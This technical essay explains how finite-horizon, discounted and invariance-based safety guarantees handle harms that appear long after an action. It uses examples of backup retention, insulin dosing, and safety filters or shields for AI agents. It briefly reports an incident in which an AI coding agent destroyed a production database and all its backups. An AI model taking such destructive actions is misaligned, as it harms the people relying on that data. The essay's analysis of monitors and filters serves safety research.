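# Harms that appear long after the action: what finite-horizon, discounted and invariance-based safety guarantees can promise

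## Safety guarantees and the time they cover

In control engineering, a safety guarantee is a proof about a mathematical model of a system. An engineer describes how the system changes from one moment to the next, marks the states that count as harm, and shows that some way of running the system avoids those states. Engineers have built such proofs for cars, for drones, and for aircraft that must keep their distance from each other. In the last few years, researchers have begun to apply the same mathematics to AI agents, which are programs that use large language models to make purchases, change settings and write to databases.

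Every safety proof covers some period of time, from a few seconds to the whole future. The length of that period matters a great deal when harm arrives months after the action that caused it, but hardly at all when harm is almost immediate, as when a car is about to hit a wall.

Harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, treat this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. Their example is a car accelerating towards a traffic jam, which has not hit anything yet but will soon be unable to brake in time. In another example, a chatbot tells a child to fetch a bowl for the microwave without saying what kind, and a few minutes later the child puts in a metal one. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about agents, whose actions can look safe at the current step but cause irreversible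 damage later.

### States, margins and the worst moment

The *state* of a system is everything about it that affects what happens next. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, describes a small car on a race track with five numbers: two for position, and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. An *action* is what the controller chooses at each step, which for the car is a pair of accelerations. A *disturbance* is anything else that affects the system and that the controller can't control, such as wind, another driver, or a colleague who edits the same settings. The model is a rule that takes the present state, the action and the disturbance and returns the next state.

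To get a guarantee, an analyst bounds the disturbance and assumes the worst within those bounds. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, model this as a game between two players with opposite aims. One aircraft is the controller and another is the disturbance, which sees the controller's current move before choosing its own. The assumption makes sense even for wind, which does not observe the pilot, because for any move the pilot makes, one of the possible winds will be the worst. Bajcsy and Fisac treat the human user of an AI system as the disturbance, and limit that user to behaviour the designers think conceivable.

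The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, which the system must never enter. In Bansal and colleagues' aircraft example, it contains every state in which the two aircraft are less than five miles apart. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) defines it for an AI shopping assistant as all bank balances below the user's monthly cost of living. Choosing the failure set is harder when the harm appears long after the action.

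The *safety margin*, written ℓ, attaches a number to each state. It is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it, and usually it measures the distance to the edge. A balance of $2,600 against living costs of $2,000 has a margin of 600. Where there are several rules, the margin is the smallest of the separate distances. Wang and colleagues combine the car's distance from the track's edge with its distance from the limits on speed and turning, so that breaking any one rule turns the whole margin negative. (Some papers use the opposite signs.)

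The *safety value* of a state is the lowest margin that the system will ever meet from there, if the controller takes the best available actions and the disturbance does its worst. For a *horizon* of T steps, which is how far ahead the analysis looks, it is

V(x, T) = max over ways of acting, min over disturbances, of the smallest among ℓ(x₀), ℓ(x₁), …, ℓ(x_T),

where x₀ = x is the state now and the others are the states that follow. Suppose the shopper's margins over four months come out at 600, 150, −40 and 900, and that no other way of spending would have done better. The safety value is −40, and the recovery in the fourth month counts for nothing. Reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error, usually maximises a total instead, and in a total a good month can pay for a bad one.

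To compute the value, one starts at T = 0, where it is just the present margin, and adds a step at a time:

V(x, T + 1) = min { ℓ(x), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(next state, T) }.

The value over T+1 steps is the smaller of the current margin and the best T-step value that the controller can secure from the next step. Each pass of this calculation extends the set of unsafe states one step further back from the failure set.

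### The tube, and what lies outside it

The *backward reachable tube* for a horizon T is the set of states from which no controller can prevent entry into the failure set within T steps, which are the states where V(x, T) is negative. Bansal and colleagues distinguish it from the backward reachable *set*, which concerns only the system's state at step T. Safety analysis needs the tube, because a system that enters the failure set at step 3 has failed even if it is outside that set at step 10.

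Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, use the example of an object moving along a line on which the stretch from −2 to 2 is forbidden. The controller can change the object's speed by at most 1 unit per unit of time. If the object starts 4 units from the forbidden stretch and heads towards it at speed 3, it needs 3²/2 = 4.5 units to stop, so it cannot avoid entering. Even under full braking, it crosses the edge after 2 units of time, because 3 × 2 − 2²/2 = 4. The starting state is therefore outside the tube for a horizon of 1 but inside it for any horizon of 2 or more.

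The tube never shrinks as T grows, because if failure within T steps is unavoidable, failure within T + 1 steps is too. The extra step can also add states whose failure takes slightly longer. The tube may eventually stop growing. If nothing moves faster than speed 3, for example, the tube is complete at T = 3, because an object at that speed either stops or enters the forbidden stretch within 3 units of time. For the race car, Wang and colleagues' computation converged at a horizon of five seconds.

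A state is *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a failure but failure can no longer be prevented. The *point of no return* is the moment the system enters such a state, and the *onset delay* is the time from that moment to the harm. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) mark a closely related gap in recordings of humanoid robots. It runs from the frame in which a learned safety value first predicts that the robot will not recover under its current controller to the frame in which the robot violates the safety condition.

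As the tube grows, the region outside it shrinks. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues, 2009) describes this shrinking as a procedure. The region starts as the set of all acceptable states. Each round removes the states from which every acceptable action leads out of the region, and the procedure ends when a round removes nothing. From any remaining state, the system can stay acceptable forever. The paper applies the procedure to the hake and anchovy fisheries off Peru, where a manager wants both stocks and both catches to stay above a minimum every year.

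The states that remain at the end form a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states outside the failure set in which the controller can keep the system forever. Testing a candidate set requires looking only one step ahead. Each state in the set must have an action that keeps the system in the set at the next step, under every possible disturbance. Since the next state is also in the set, the same is true at every later step. The largest such set is the *viability kernel*. *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) states that the largest controlled invariant set is everything outside the infinite-horizon tube.

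Ocaña Anaya and colleagues note that the shrinking regions always contain the viability kernel, but that their limit as T goes to infinity equals the kernel only under certain conditions. For example, suppose the controller's one action is to name a number n, and failure follows n days later. The controller can outlast any given horizon by naming a larger number, but it always fails eventually. This difference between the limit and the kernel cannot arise when the list of actions is finite.

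### What a safety filter does with these sets

A *safety filter* checks each action that a controller or an AI agent proposes, and replaces those that would make failure unavoidable. Wang and colleagues divide it into a fallback policy designed only to keep the system safe, a monitor that checks the proposed action, and an intervention scheme that replaces the action if it fails the check. If the viability kernel is known, the monitor only has to check whether an action taken in the kernel leads to another state in the kernel. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) states that, for a system without disturbances, meeting this condition with every action is both necessary and sufficient for safety.

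A filter built on the exact kernel is the least restrictive one possible, and intervenes only at the last moment when intervention still works. In a vehicle this can make the driving jerky, because the fallback repeatedly takes control at the boundary and then returns it. Some filters instead select the safe action closest to the one proposed. For AI agents the usual fallback has been refusal. Pandya and colleagues object that refusal is also an action with consequences, since an agent that declines to steer a fast car near an obstacle has caused the crash. Their filter learns a recovery policy along with the monitor.

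Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor approves the fallback in the starting state, the filtered system stays out of the failure set at every later time, whatever the agent proposes and whatever people do within the assumed bounds. In practice, the guarantee holds only as far as the monitor's forecasts are right and people stay within those bounds. It still holds with a clumsy fallback, but the agent may operate in a smaller region and the filter must intervene more often.

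### Fixed horizon, discounting, all time

With a fixed horizon, the analyst picks a number of steps and shows that the system can avoid the failure set for that long. This suits a task that ends, such as a landing, and keeps the computation and the model manageable. The guarantee covers only those steps, so the system could fail one step later without contradicting the proof.

Discounting keeps the whole future in the calculation but gives later events less weight. Each step of delay multiplies an event's weight by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1. The motive is largely computational. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) introduced discounting because the undiscounted calculation can settle on a wrong answer if it starts from a bad guess. With a discount, each pass shrinks the difference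 between any two guesses, so every starting guess leads to the same answer, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms can be used. Pandya and colleagues train their filter for language-model agents this way. Chen and colleagues mention another reading of γ, as the probability that the episode continues for another step. On that reading, a late failure has little weight because the episode will probably end before it happens, an assumption that doesn't suit a company's archive.

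A guarantee for all time rests on a controlled invariant set. If the system starts inside such a set and the controller keeps it there, the guarantee needs no time limit. Wang and colleagues, who concentrate on guarantees of this kind, note that for many systems the finite-horizon value stops changing once the controller has had enough time to react. This is why a five-second horizon could replace an infinite one on the race track. The mathematics does not require the necessary time to be short, however, and the guarantee holds only as long as the model describes the world.

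### The backup example

A company's working copy of some records is damaged, nobody has noticed, and the only intact copy is in a backup. On day 0, an AI agent asked to cut storage costs shortens how long the company keeps its backups. On day 7, the backup system applies the new rule and deletes the intact copy. On day 207, someone needs the records and nobody can restore them. Each time step in this example is one day.

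| Day | Event | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent shortens backup retention | the action |
| 7 | The system purges the only intact copy | point of no return |
| 207 | Someone needs the records and nobody can restore them | the harm |
| 207 or later | Someone finds out what has been lost | detection |

The onset delay is 200 days. Until the purge, anyone with the right permissions can restore the old setting without losing anything. From day 7 on, the state is irrecoverable, even though every service runs and every dashboard may be green. If the date of the request is fixed in advance, as for an audit, the state on day 7 is outside the tube for a horizon of 199 days and inside it for a horizon of 200. If anyone might ask for the records at any time, a worst-case analysis would have to allow for a request on day 8. Detection can also lag behind the harm, for example when a restore job puts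 back a damaged file that nobody opens for another month.

In the backup example, nearly all of the delay falls after the point of no return, when people can prepare for the loss but can no longer prevent it. Real incidents distribute the delay differently. Google Cloud reported that its operators left a parameter blank while setting up a private cloud for the Australian pension fund UniSuper. According to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, the blank gave the installation a fixed term of one year, after which the system deleted it without notifying the customer. Here the delay came before the point of no return, and a correction at any time during that year would have prevented the deletion. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an incident with almost no delay. A coding agent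 destroyed the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in nine seconds, and a 30-hour outage followed.

Whether the change on day 0 is harmless or fatal depends on who can act during the following six days. A least restrictive safety filter would have allowed the change if it was going to be on duty all week, because the fallback could still restore the old setting on day 6. If the filter watches only the agent's own session, which ends on day 0, that day is its last chance to prevent the harm.

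Anyone who gives or judges a guarantee for a system like this one therefore needs to know what a fixed horizon, a discounted calculation or a proof for all time allows them to promise about day 207. If the records are still lost, they also need to know whether to attribute the loss to the change on day 0 or to the failure to undo it by day 6.

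## Describing a delayed harm so that an analysis can see it

The safety calculation starts from the failure set and works backwards through the model, so it can connect an action to a late harm only if the model contains every step in between. In the backup example, suppose an engineer models a company with three variables: whether its services are running, how much storage it uses, and how long it keeps backups. Two companies with the same values for all three on day 8 are in the same state in this model, even if one still has an intact copy of the records on a disk in another office and the other has none.

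The safety value depends only on the state and the horizon, so both companies get the same value at any given horizon. Extending the horizon from 30 days to 300 doesn't distinguish them, because nothing in the model determines which company could answer a request for the records. Both companies come out safe if the engineer assumes that restores work. A worst-case analysis that assumes any restore might fail classifies both as unsafe, along with every company that never changed its settings.

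A model that separates the two needs a variable for whether an intact backup exists. The full chain then looks like this:

| Variable | Day 0, after the change | Day 6 | Day 7 | Day 207 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup retention | short | short | short | short |
| Days until the purge | 7 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Working copy intact | no | no | no | no |
| Intact backup exists | yes | yes | no | no |
| Someone has requested the records | no | no | no | yes |

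The failure set contains the states in which someone has requested the records and neither copy is intact. States have no natural distance to the edge of this set, so the safety margin can be 1 outside it and −1 inside. Once both copies are gone, no action in the model can restore either, so the state on day 7 is irrecoverable.

The company may not know whether an intact backup exists until someone tries to restore it. Pandya and colleagues note that because an AI agent is uncertain, one of its internal states can correspond to several real states. A strict rule accepts an internal state only if none of those real states is in the failure set. They use a single best estimate instead, to keep their presentation simple. An agent that wrongly believes an intact backup exists would pass a check based on that estimate. Under the strict rule, it would have to allow for a missing backup until it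 had run a test restore.

They also build the agent's state from its recent observations and actions, such as everything that fits in the language model's context window. This history can replace the missing variable only if it reaches back far enough and contains the right fact. If a log entry records only that the system purged old backups on day 7, the agent can't learn from it that one of them was the last intact copy.

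### What different delays add to the state

The simplest delay is a fixed lag between a command and its effect. In *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021), the controller predicts the state in which a new command will take effect, which requires both the current state and the earlier commands that are still pending. It then applies an ordinary safety rule to the predicted state. The proof must assume that the system stays safe during the first lag, before any new command can take effect. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) use the same remedy and describe how, without it, the controller responds too late and then overcorrects.

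With daily steps, a lag of seven days adds at most seven past actions to the state. In continuous time, if a system's motion depends on its own past, its state can't be written as a short list like this. *Control Barrier Functionals* (Kiss, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines safe sets in an infinite-dimensional space, where each point is the system's entire history over a recent interval.

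Some harm builds up until it passes a threshold. High blood glucose, for example, damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, though no single reading is disastrous. The safety value depends only on the worst single moment, so it does not capture this kind of harm unless the state includes a running total, such as the hours spent above a limit. The failure set is then a range of values of that total. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) provides a formal language for requirements on the total time that a condition holds, and applies it to 100 simulated glucose traces.

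To represent a dormant fault, a model needs a variable for the fault and a trigger. For UniSuper's private cloud, the trigger was a clock, so a countdown in the state would have been enough. In the backup example, the trigger is a person's request, which belongs among the disturbances. If the analyst leaves out such requests, the missing backup never causes harm in the model.

When an action causes harm through other people's decisions, the state has to include what those people know and intend. Bajcsy and Fisac divide the state into the world, the human's internal state and the AI's internal state, and in general neither the human nor the AI has access to all three. In their microwave example, the danger depends on the child's plan as well as on the bowl. In one of Pandya and colleagues' test cases, an assistant advises a driver. The advice affects the car only through the driver's steering,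 so the model has to include how the driver responds to advice.

Harm can also be present without anyone noticing. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set from an inferred one, which contains the internal states in which the AI judges that failure may have occurred. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision, but a chatbot may not detect that a racist remark has hurt someone. Their filter keeps the system out of the inferred set, so its guarantee can hold while a real harm goes undetected, such as damage to a file that nobody has opened. People can respond only to damage they know about, so an analyst can add a variable for whether anyone has found it, but the failure set should still depend on the damage itself.

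### Where to draw the failure set

Once the model contains the chain, the analyst must decide which part of it counts as failure. The obvious choice is the visible harm on day 207, but the analyst could also choose the point of no return on day 7 or a precursor such as the changed setting. The look-ahead in this table runs from day 0 and assumes that nobody reverses the change.

| What counts as failure | Look-ahead | Harmless actions it forbids | What the analyst must know beforehand |
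|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs the records and nobody can restore them | 207 days | none, if the model is right | every step of the chain, including when people ask for records |
| No intact copy exists | 7 days | deleting records that nobody will ever need | which records matter and where all the copies are |
| Retention is below a set minimum | 1 day | shortening retention for data with good copies elsewhere | that this setting can lead to a loss, and which minimum is enough |

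With an exact model, the first choice leads to the second. If a request can come on any day, then a state with no intact copy is one step from failure in the worst case, and the calculation automatically adds it to the unsafe states. Drawing the line at day 7 means the analyst adds such states by hand, without having to predict who will ask for which records over the next 200 days. The drawback is that the company must keep records that nobody would have asked for. The analysis then protects the company's ability to recover, which also matters for guarantees with no time limit.

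The precursor is the easiest to check, since a filter only has to compare the new retention setting with the minimum. But somebody has to know in advance that this setting matters, out of the hundreds in a cloud account, and that is much less obvious before an incident than after one. A rule about retention also doesn't prevent the same loss from happening in other ways, such as an agent deleting the backup directly. Pandya and colleagues argue for defining failure by outcomes, such as the user's bank balance. They criticise guardrails trained on the wording of an agent's output, because wording can be a poor guide to what happens next.

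### Insulin that is still acting

Automated insulin delivery is an engineered system with a long delay. People with type 1 diabetes don't produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The device, often called an artificial pancreas, combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a control algorithm. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the insulin these pumps use starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* adds that it may keep working for up to eight hours, and describes the delayed action as the main difficulty for control algorithms.

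An insulin pump can't take back insulin it has delivered. *In-silico Risk Analysis of Personalized Artificial Pancreas Controllers via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) points out that the device can only lower glucose. Food would raise it, but a sleeping patient can't eat. An overdose at bedtime can therefore make dangerously low glucose unavoidable while the glucose reading is still normal.

Two patients with the same glucose reading may need very different doses of insulin. In Ellingsen's master's thesis, *Safety constraints in an artificial β-cell* (2008), each unit of insulin lowers one simulated patient's glucose by 11.2 mg/dL. This patient needs 5 units to go from 156 mg/dL to a target of 100. If 5 units from an earlier dose have not yet acted, a controller that uses only the glucose reading gives another 5. Without a meal, the patient's glucose then falls to about 44, and levels below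 60 impair brain function.

The missing variable is *insulin on board*, the amount from earlier doses that is still active. Ellingsen computes it at each step k as

IOB(k) = f(1)·u(k−1) + f(2)·u(k−2) + …,

where u(k−i) is the insulin delivered i steps ago beyond the patient's background need, and f(i) is the fraction still active. Deliveries below the background rate count as negative. The controller adds the insulin needed to correct the current reading to the insulin needed for meals, subtracts the insulin on board, and treats the result as an upper limit on the dose. The limit never drops below the background rate.

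In Ellingsen's simulation of a day with three meals, the limit cut the time spent with low glucose from 14.4% to 1.5%, without significantly increasing the time spent too high. In the journal version, *Safety Constraints in an Artificial Pancreatic β Cell* (Ellingsen, Dassau and colleagues, 2009), low glucose occurred in 50% of simulations without the limit and 10% with it. Ellingsen also notes in the thesis that the limit makes the controller more conservative than the most effective treatment would be. The result also depends on the curve f. Some pumps let the user set the duration of insulin action from two to eight hours, and if that setting is too short, the calculation leaves out insulin that is still working.

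No sensor in these systems measures insulin, so the added variable is an estimate. *The effect of insulin feedback on closed loop glucose control* (2011) tested such an estimate on eight adults over about 30 hours. The predicted insulin levels had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones. Even so, three of the eight adults needed extra carbohydrates after breakfast on the second day.

An insulin-on-board limit is a precursor rule, since the insulin itself isn't the harm. *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints for a Hybrid Artificial Pancreas* (Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues, 2020) sets different limits for fasting and for the hours after a meal, when the body needs more insulin.

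Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared two safety filters for insulin controllers that were trained on one simulated patient at a time and tested on others. One filter used fixed thresholds for glucose and insulin on board. The other used a learned model to forecast glucose for two hours after each candidate dose, and discouraged doses whose forecast fell below 80 mg/dL. That threshold is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for forecasting errors.

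The fixed thresholds often did worse than no filter. Large corrections pushed glucose too low, the filter then recommended food, and glucose rose again. The forecasting filter increased the time patients with type 1 diabetes spent in the target range by 3 to 8 percentage points for six of the eight controllers, and barely changed it for the other two. The fixed thresholds could work better with a very poor controller, because the forecasting filter only adjusts the controller's own preferences.

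*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and proves that, within a model, glucose stays in range for all time. The model's state has three parts: glucose, insulin in the blood, and the delayed action of that insulin on glucose. At the lower limit the pump is already off, so the body must raise glucose faster than the remaining insulin lowers it. With the paper's average values, a patient whose normal level is 80 mg/dL recovers from 70 mg/dL at 0.28 mg/dL per minute, so the remaining insulin must lower glucose more slowly than that.

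Glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL in all 300 simulations with varied patients and meals. In a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, six virtual patients eating three meals a day spent 93.4% of the time in that range and the rest above it. The proof covers all time but only for a three-variable model, so one should expect a good average rather than a guarantee outside that model.

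Devices on the market can work with much shorter forecasts. According to *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, Control-IQ predicts glucose only 30 minutes ahead, using sensor readings and the record of delivered insulin. It starts to reduce insulin when the forecast drops below 112.5 mg/dL, long before the level is dangerous, which makes up for some of the short look-ahead. Trials in people support automated delivery more generally. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports a trial in which 21 children spent 2.04% of their inpatient time below 70 mg/dL with a closed-loop system and 7.06% without it.

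### People as a disturbance

The patient can also give insulin. If someone forgets a mealtime dose, the closed-loop system detects the rise in glucose and delivers extra insulin, but the person may remember an hour later and take the full dose as well. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that the dose calculator may leave out insulin the closed loop has already delivered. *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise* reports that the active insulin figure on one marketed system, CamAPS FX, excludes the algorithm's own deliveries. Users can get a more realistic view by turning the phone sideways. The state variable exists in this case, but the person choosing the dose may not have its value.

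Like any disturbance, such behaviour needs bounds. Singh and colleagues allow any meal pattern in which glucose enters the blood at a rate between zero and a fixed maximum. Their model does not include extra insulin that a person injects. If it allowed any dose at any time, no pump controller could guarantee safety, because a pump cannot remove insulin.

Bajcsy and Fisac let the bounds depend on the AI's information about the person. The bounds can range from everything the person could do to only normal behaviour. A designer might, for example, exclude people who knowingly harm themselves. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that rigid, pessimistic bounds have often made automated systems overcautious even in ordinary interactions. They suggest using language models to generate plausible human responses and deriving better bounds from those.

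Worst-case assumptions work reasonably well when another driver has three seconds to make a mistake, but not when people have months to act. If people at the company have ten possible actions each day, there are 10²⁰⁷ possible sequences by day 207, and the safety value is negative if the agent has no defence against even one of them. An administrator with the right permissions could delete the backup on any of those days, which makes the starting state unsafe whatever the agent does on day 0, even if it does nothing. A safety filter would then have no safe action to substitute for the one it rejects, and the analysis couldn't distinguish a reckless change from a sensible one.

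Generous assumptions cause the opposite problem. If the analyst assumes that someone reviews every changed setting within five days and restores the old one where necessary, shortening retention always counts as safe, because the analyst has made the reviewer part of the controller.

A useful bound for the backup example lies somewhere in between. It allows people to ask for the records on any day and to overlook the changed setting, but assumes they don't delete backups themselves. If the old setting would have kept the copy past day 207, then under this bound leaving the setting alone is safe over that period, and shortening it is unsafe unless the agent or its filter restores it by day 6. The analyst could also allow a limited number of human mistakes by adding the number made so far as a state variable. Whoever relies on the result has to check these assumptions about people as carefully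 as the ones about software. For example, the guarantee doesn't cover a colleague accidentally deleting the copy on day 90, because that is outside the bound.

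## Checking a fixed number of steps ahead

After specifying the model, the failure set and the bounds on other people's behaviour, the analyst must choose how many steps ahead to check. For a fixed horizon of T steps, a positive safety value V(x, T) means that the controller can keep the system out of the failure set now and at each of the next T steps, for any disturbance within its bounds. The guarantee does not cover later steps, so at step T the system may be in a state from which it cannot avoid failure.

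This limit comes from the recursion for the safety value, which starts at the last step with only the margin at that moment. The calculation doesn't include anything that happens afterwards, so at the last step a car moving at full speed one metre from a wall gets the same value as a car parked one metre from the wall.

In the backup example, suppose the company knows that an auditor will ask for the records on day 207. The calculation starts with one unsafe state, which is having no intact copy on day 207. The first pass adds having no intact copy on day 206, the second adds the same for day 205, and after 200 passes the unsafe states reach back to day 7. The next pass adds nothing, because on day 6 the controller can still restore the old setting. The backward reachable tube is complete at a horizon of 200 days, and any shorter horizon misses part of it.

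### When a short horizon is enough

Suppose a vehicle heading for a wall has a top speed of 3 metres per second and can slow down by 2 metres per second every second. Under full braking it stops within 3/2 = 1.5 seconds. By then it has either stopped safely or crashed, as with the object on a line described earlier, so a horizon of 1.5 seconds is enough to guarantee safety for all time, provided the wall doesn't move.

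A one-second horizon is too short. At top speed the vehicle needs 2.25 metres to stop, but it covers only 2 metres in the first second of full braking. The check therefore raises no alarm until the wall is 2 metres away, 25 centimetres too late. The vehicle then brakes fully and hits the wall a second later at 1 metre per second.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that plan a few steps ahead. A plan can satisfy every constraint within the horizon and still leave the robot moving at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond it. Lengthening the horizon postpones the problem and increases the computation each plan requires. A 1.5-second horizon is long enough for the vehicle because its top speed and brakes limit the time between a failure becoming unavoidable and the failure happening, but a company's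 archive has no such physical limit.

### A 30-day check on a 200-day delay

Suppose the company runs a 30-day check every morning. On day 0 the check covers the period up to day 30, finds no request for the records, and passes. On day 7 the backup system purges the last intact copy. The check now reaches day 37 and passes again. It first raises an alarm on day 177, when the audit falls within the next 30 days. By then the copy has been gone for 170 days and no action can bring it back, although the company can still warn the auditor.

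Each earlier pass correctly established that the company could get through the next 30 days without a failure, and it did. But a pass today doesn't imply a pass tomorrow. If V(x, 30) is positive, the controller has an action that leads to a state where V(next state, 29) is positive, which covers only the remaining 29 days. A 30-day guarantee from the new state requires a new check, which may fail. Daily checks therefore produce a series of separate 30-day guarantees, and the series can end without warning.

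Control engineers call a system *recursively feasible* if passing a safety check now means it can always pass again. In *Policy Library CBF*, Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) built a safety filter that takes only milliseconds to simulate several fallback manoeuvres over a finite horizon. They state that the basic version lacks recursive feasibility, so a system that passes the check now may fail it after the next sensor update. They accept this because a robot among pedestrians can't certify its whole future without strong assumptions about what will appear in front of it. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a state where the system can stay safe forever, but they note that engineers often omit this requirement and still get good results. Omitting it seems reasonable for robots that fail quickly or not at all, but those results are not evidence about harms that take months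 to appear.

In the backup example, a check on day 6 needs a horizon of 201 days to reach day 207. If the filter runs only on day 0, it needs 207 days. If the model allows a request on any day, a check on day 6 needs a horizon of only two days, because it has to reach only day 8. The 30-day check fails because its model puts the request at a known, distant date. A forecast of the most likely course of events would fail in the same way, since on most days nobody asks for old records.

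### How long a hopeless state can last

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) assumes that there is a number H* such that, from any irrecoverable state, every sequence of actions leads to failure within H* steps. H* corresponds to 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and 200 days for the backup example with a fixed audit date. The engineer has to mark only the failures and does not need to know which other states are irrecoverable. The assumption excludes systems that can take arbitrarily long to fail after entering an irrecoverable state.

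Thomas and colleagues use H* to set a penalty during training. At each step the agent earns a reward between r_min and r_max, discounted by γ. If the agent enters the failure set, it stays there and receives −C at every step from then on. The penalty C has to be large enough that an unsafe action, meaning one that leads to a failure or an irrecoverable state, is never worth taking. They prove that this holds if

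C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max.

The proof compares the best possible result of an unsafe action with the worst possible result of a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent can earn at most r_max for H* steps and then gets −C forever, which adds up to at most

[r_max(1 − γ^H*) − C·γ^H*] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay out of the failure set forever and earn at least r_min at each step, for a discounted total of at least r_min/(1 − γ). We get the condition by requiring the first total to be smaller than the second and solving for C. An agent that exactly maximises its discounted total will then always choose a safe action when there is one.

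For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the condition becomes C > 1/0.99^H* − 1:

| Longest delay before failure | H* | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 10 | 0.11 |
| 200 days, in daily steps | 200 | 6.5 |
| 2 years, in daily steps | 730 | about 1,535 |
| 200 days, in hourly steps | 4,800 | about 9 × 10²⁰ |

The second and fourth rows describe the same delay. With a discount of 1% per hour, an event 200 days away has a weight of about 10⁻²¹, so the penalty has to be about 9 × 10²⁰ to compensate. If the analyst chooses an hourly discount that compounds to 1% per day, the bound returns to 6.5. The larger penalty would be useless in practice, because if the agent's model wrongly gave an action a one in 10²⁰ chance of immediate failure, that error would outweigh everything the agent could ever earn.

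Thomas and colleagues extend the proof to an agent that has to learn its model. The learned model returns a set of possible next states, which must contain the true one, and the agent assumes the worst of them. If some action still has a value of at least r_min/(1 − γ) under this assumption, the action the agent chooses is safe. In unfamiliar situations the set has to be large, so there may be no such action, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

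An appendix outlines a version for systems that involve chance, but the outline doesn't work as written. It counts an action as irrecoverable if the risk of failure is at least p even with the best later choices, and assumes that failure then follows within H steps with probability at least q. The penalty formula requires q·γ^H to be greater than p. But q cannot be greater than p, as the appendix notes, and γ^H is less than 1, so no penalty meets the requirement when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proven result is therefore about deterministic systems.

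The experiments used four simulated robots that had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without the robot's head touching the ground. Thomas and colleagues tried look-aheads of 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used it throughout, with γ = 0.99. Their agents earned rewards similar to or better than those of agents trained with several other safe-learning methods that don't use a model, and had a fraction of the safety violations, though not zero. Unlike the proof, the program averages over several learned models instead of assuming the worst, because assuming the worst had made the agents too cautious to explore. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed learning.

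Ten steps may be enough for a robot that is tipping over. In general, Thomas and colleagues treat the look-ahead as a setting that should ideally exceed H*, which they acknowledge is unknown. Anyone who applies this result to late harm has to justify a value of H* without relying on the method. For a vehicle, H* follows from the top speed and the brakes. For the archive, someone has to know the longest time that can pass before anybody needs a lost record, and the calculation won't reveal whether their estimate is too low.

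### Look-ahead shields

In reinforcement learning, a safety filter is often called a *shield*. A look-ahead shield simulates what could follow a proposed action for a fixed number of steps, and overrides the action if it would make failure within those steps unavoidable.

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) built such a shield for video games. They wrote 43 safety rules, such as not letting a gun overheat, and found that every trained agent they tested broke 24 of them. Before each move, their shield ran copies of the game five steps ahead and blocked moves that had no safe continuation. With the shield, two agents fully obeyed the rules whose violations always result from a mistake in the last ten frames. The shield could not help with a bowling game in which the player throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. One of the agents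 broke 26 of the 43 rules in every run, with or without the shield.

If the shield finds no safe path, it lets the agent take the action it had already chosen. The agent still counts as *bounded safe* under the paper's definition, which requires it to choose a safe path only where one exists. A company whose records are already gone would satisfy this definition on day 177, whatever it did next. Anyone told that a system is bounded safe therefore still needs to find out how it behaves when it has no safe option left.

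He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced the copy of the game with a model that the agent learns from experience. They point out that an agent with a bounded shield can start in a safe state and still fail if the violation lies beyond the steps the shield checks. Their shield checked two steps ahead in a grid world with forbidden squares and six steps ahead in a game about stopping a car before a cliff. In a fixed grid, it reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per episode, while a shield with access to the real game allowed none. An agent in that grid can always stay where it is, so accurate foresight of one step would have prevented every violation. The remaining violations must have come from errors in the learned model or from the limited number of futures the shield sampled, rather than from the short horizon.

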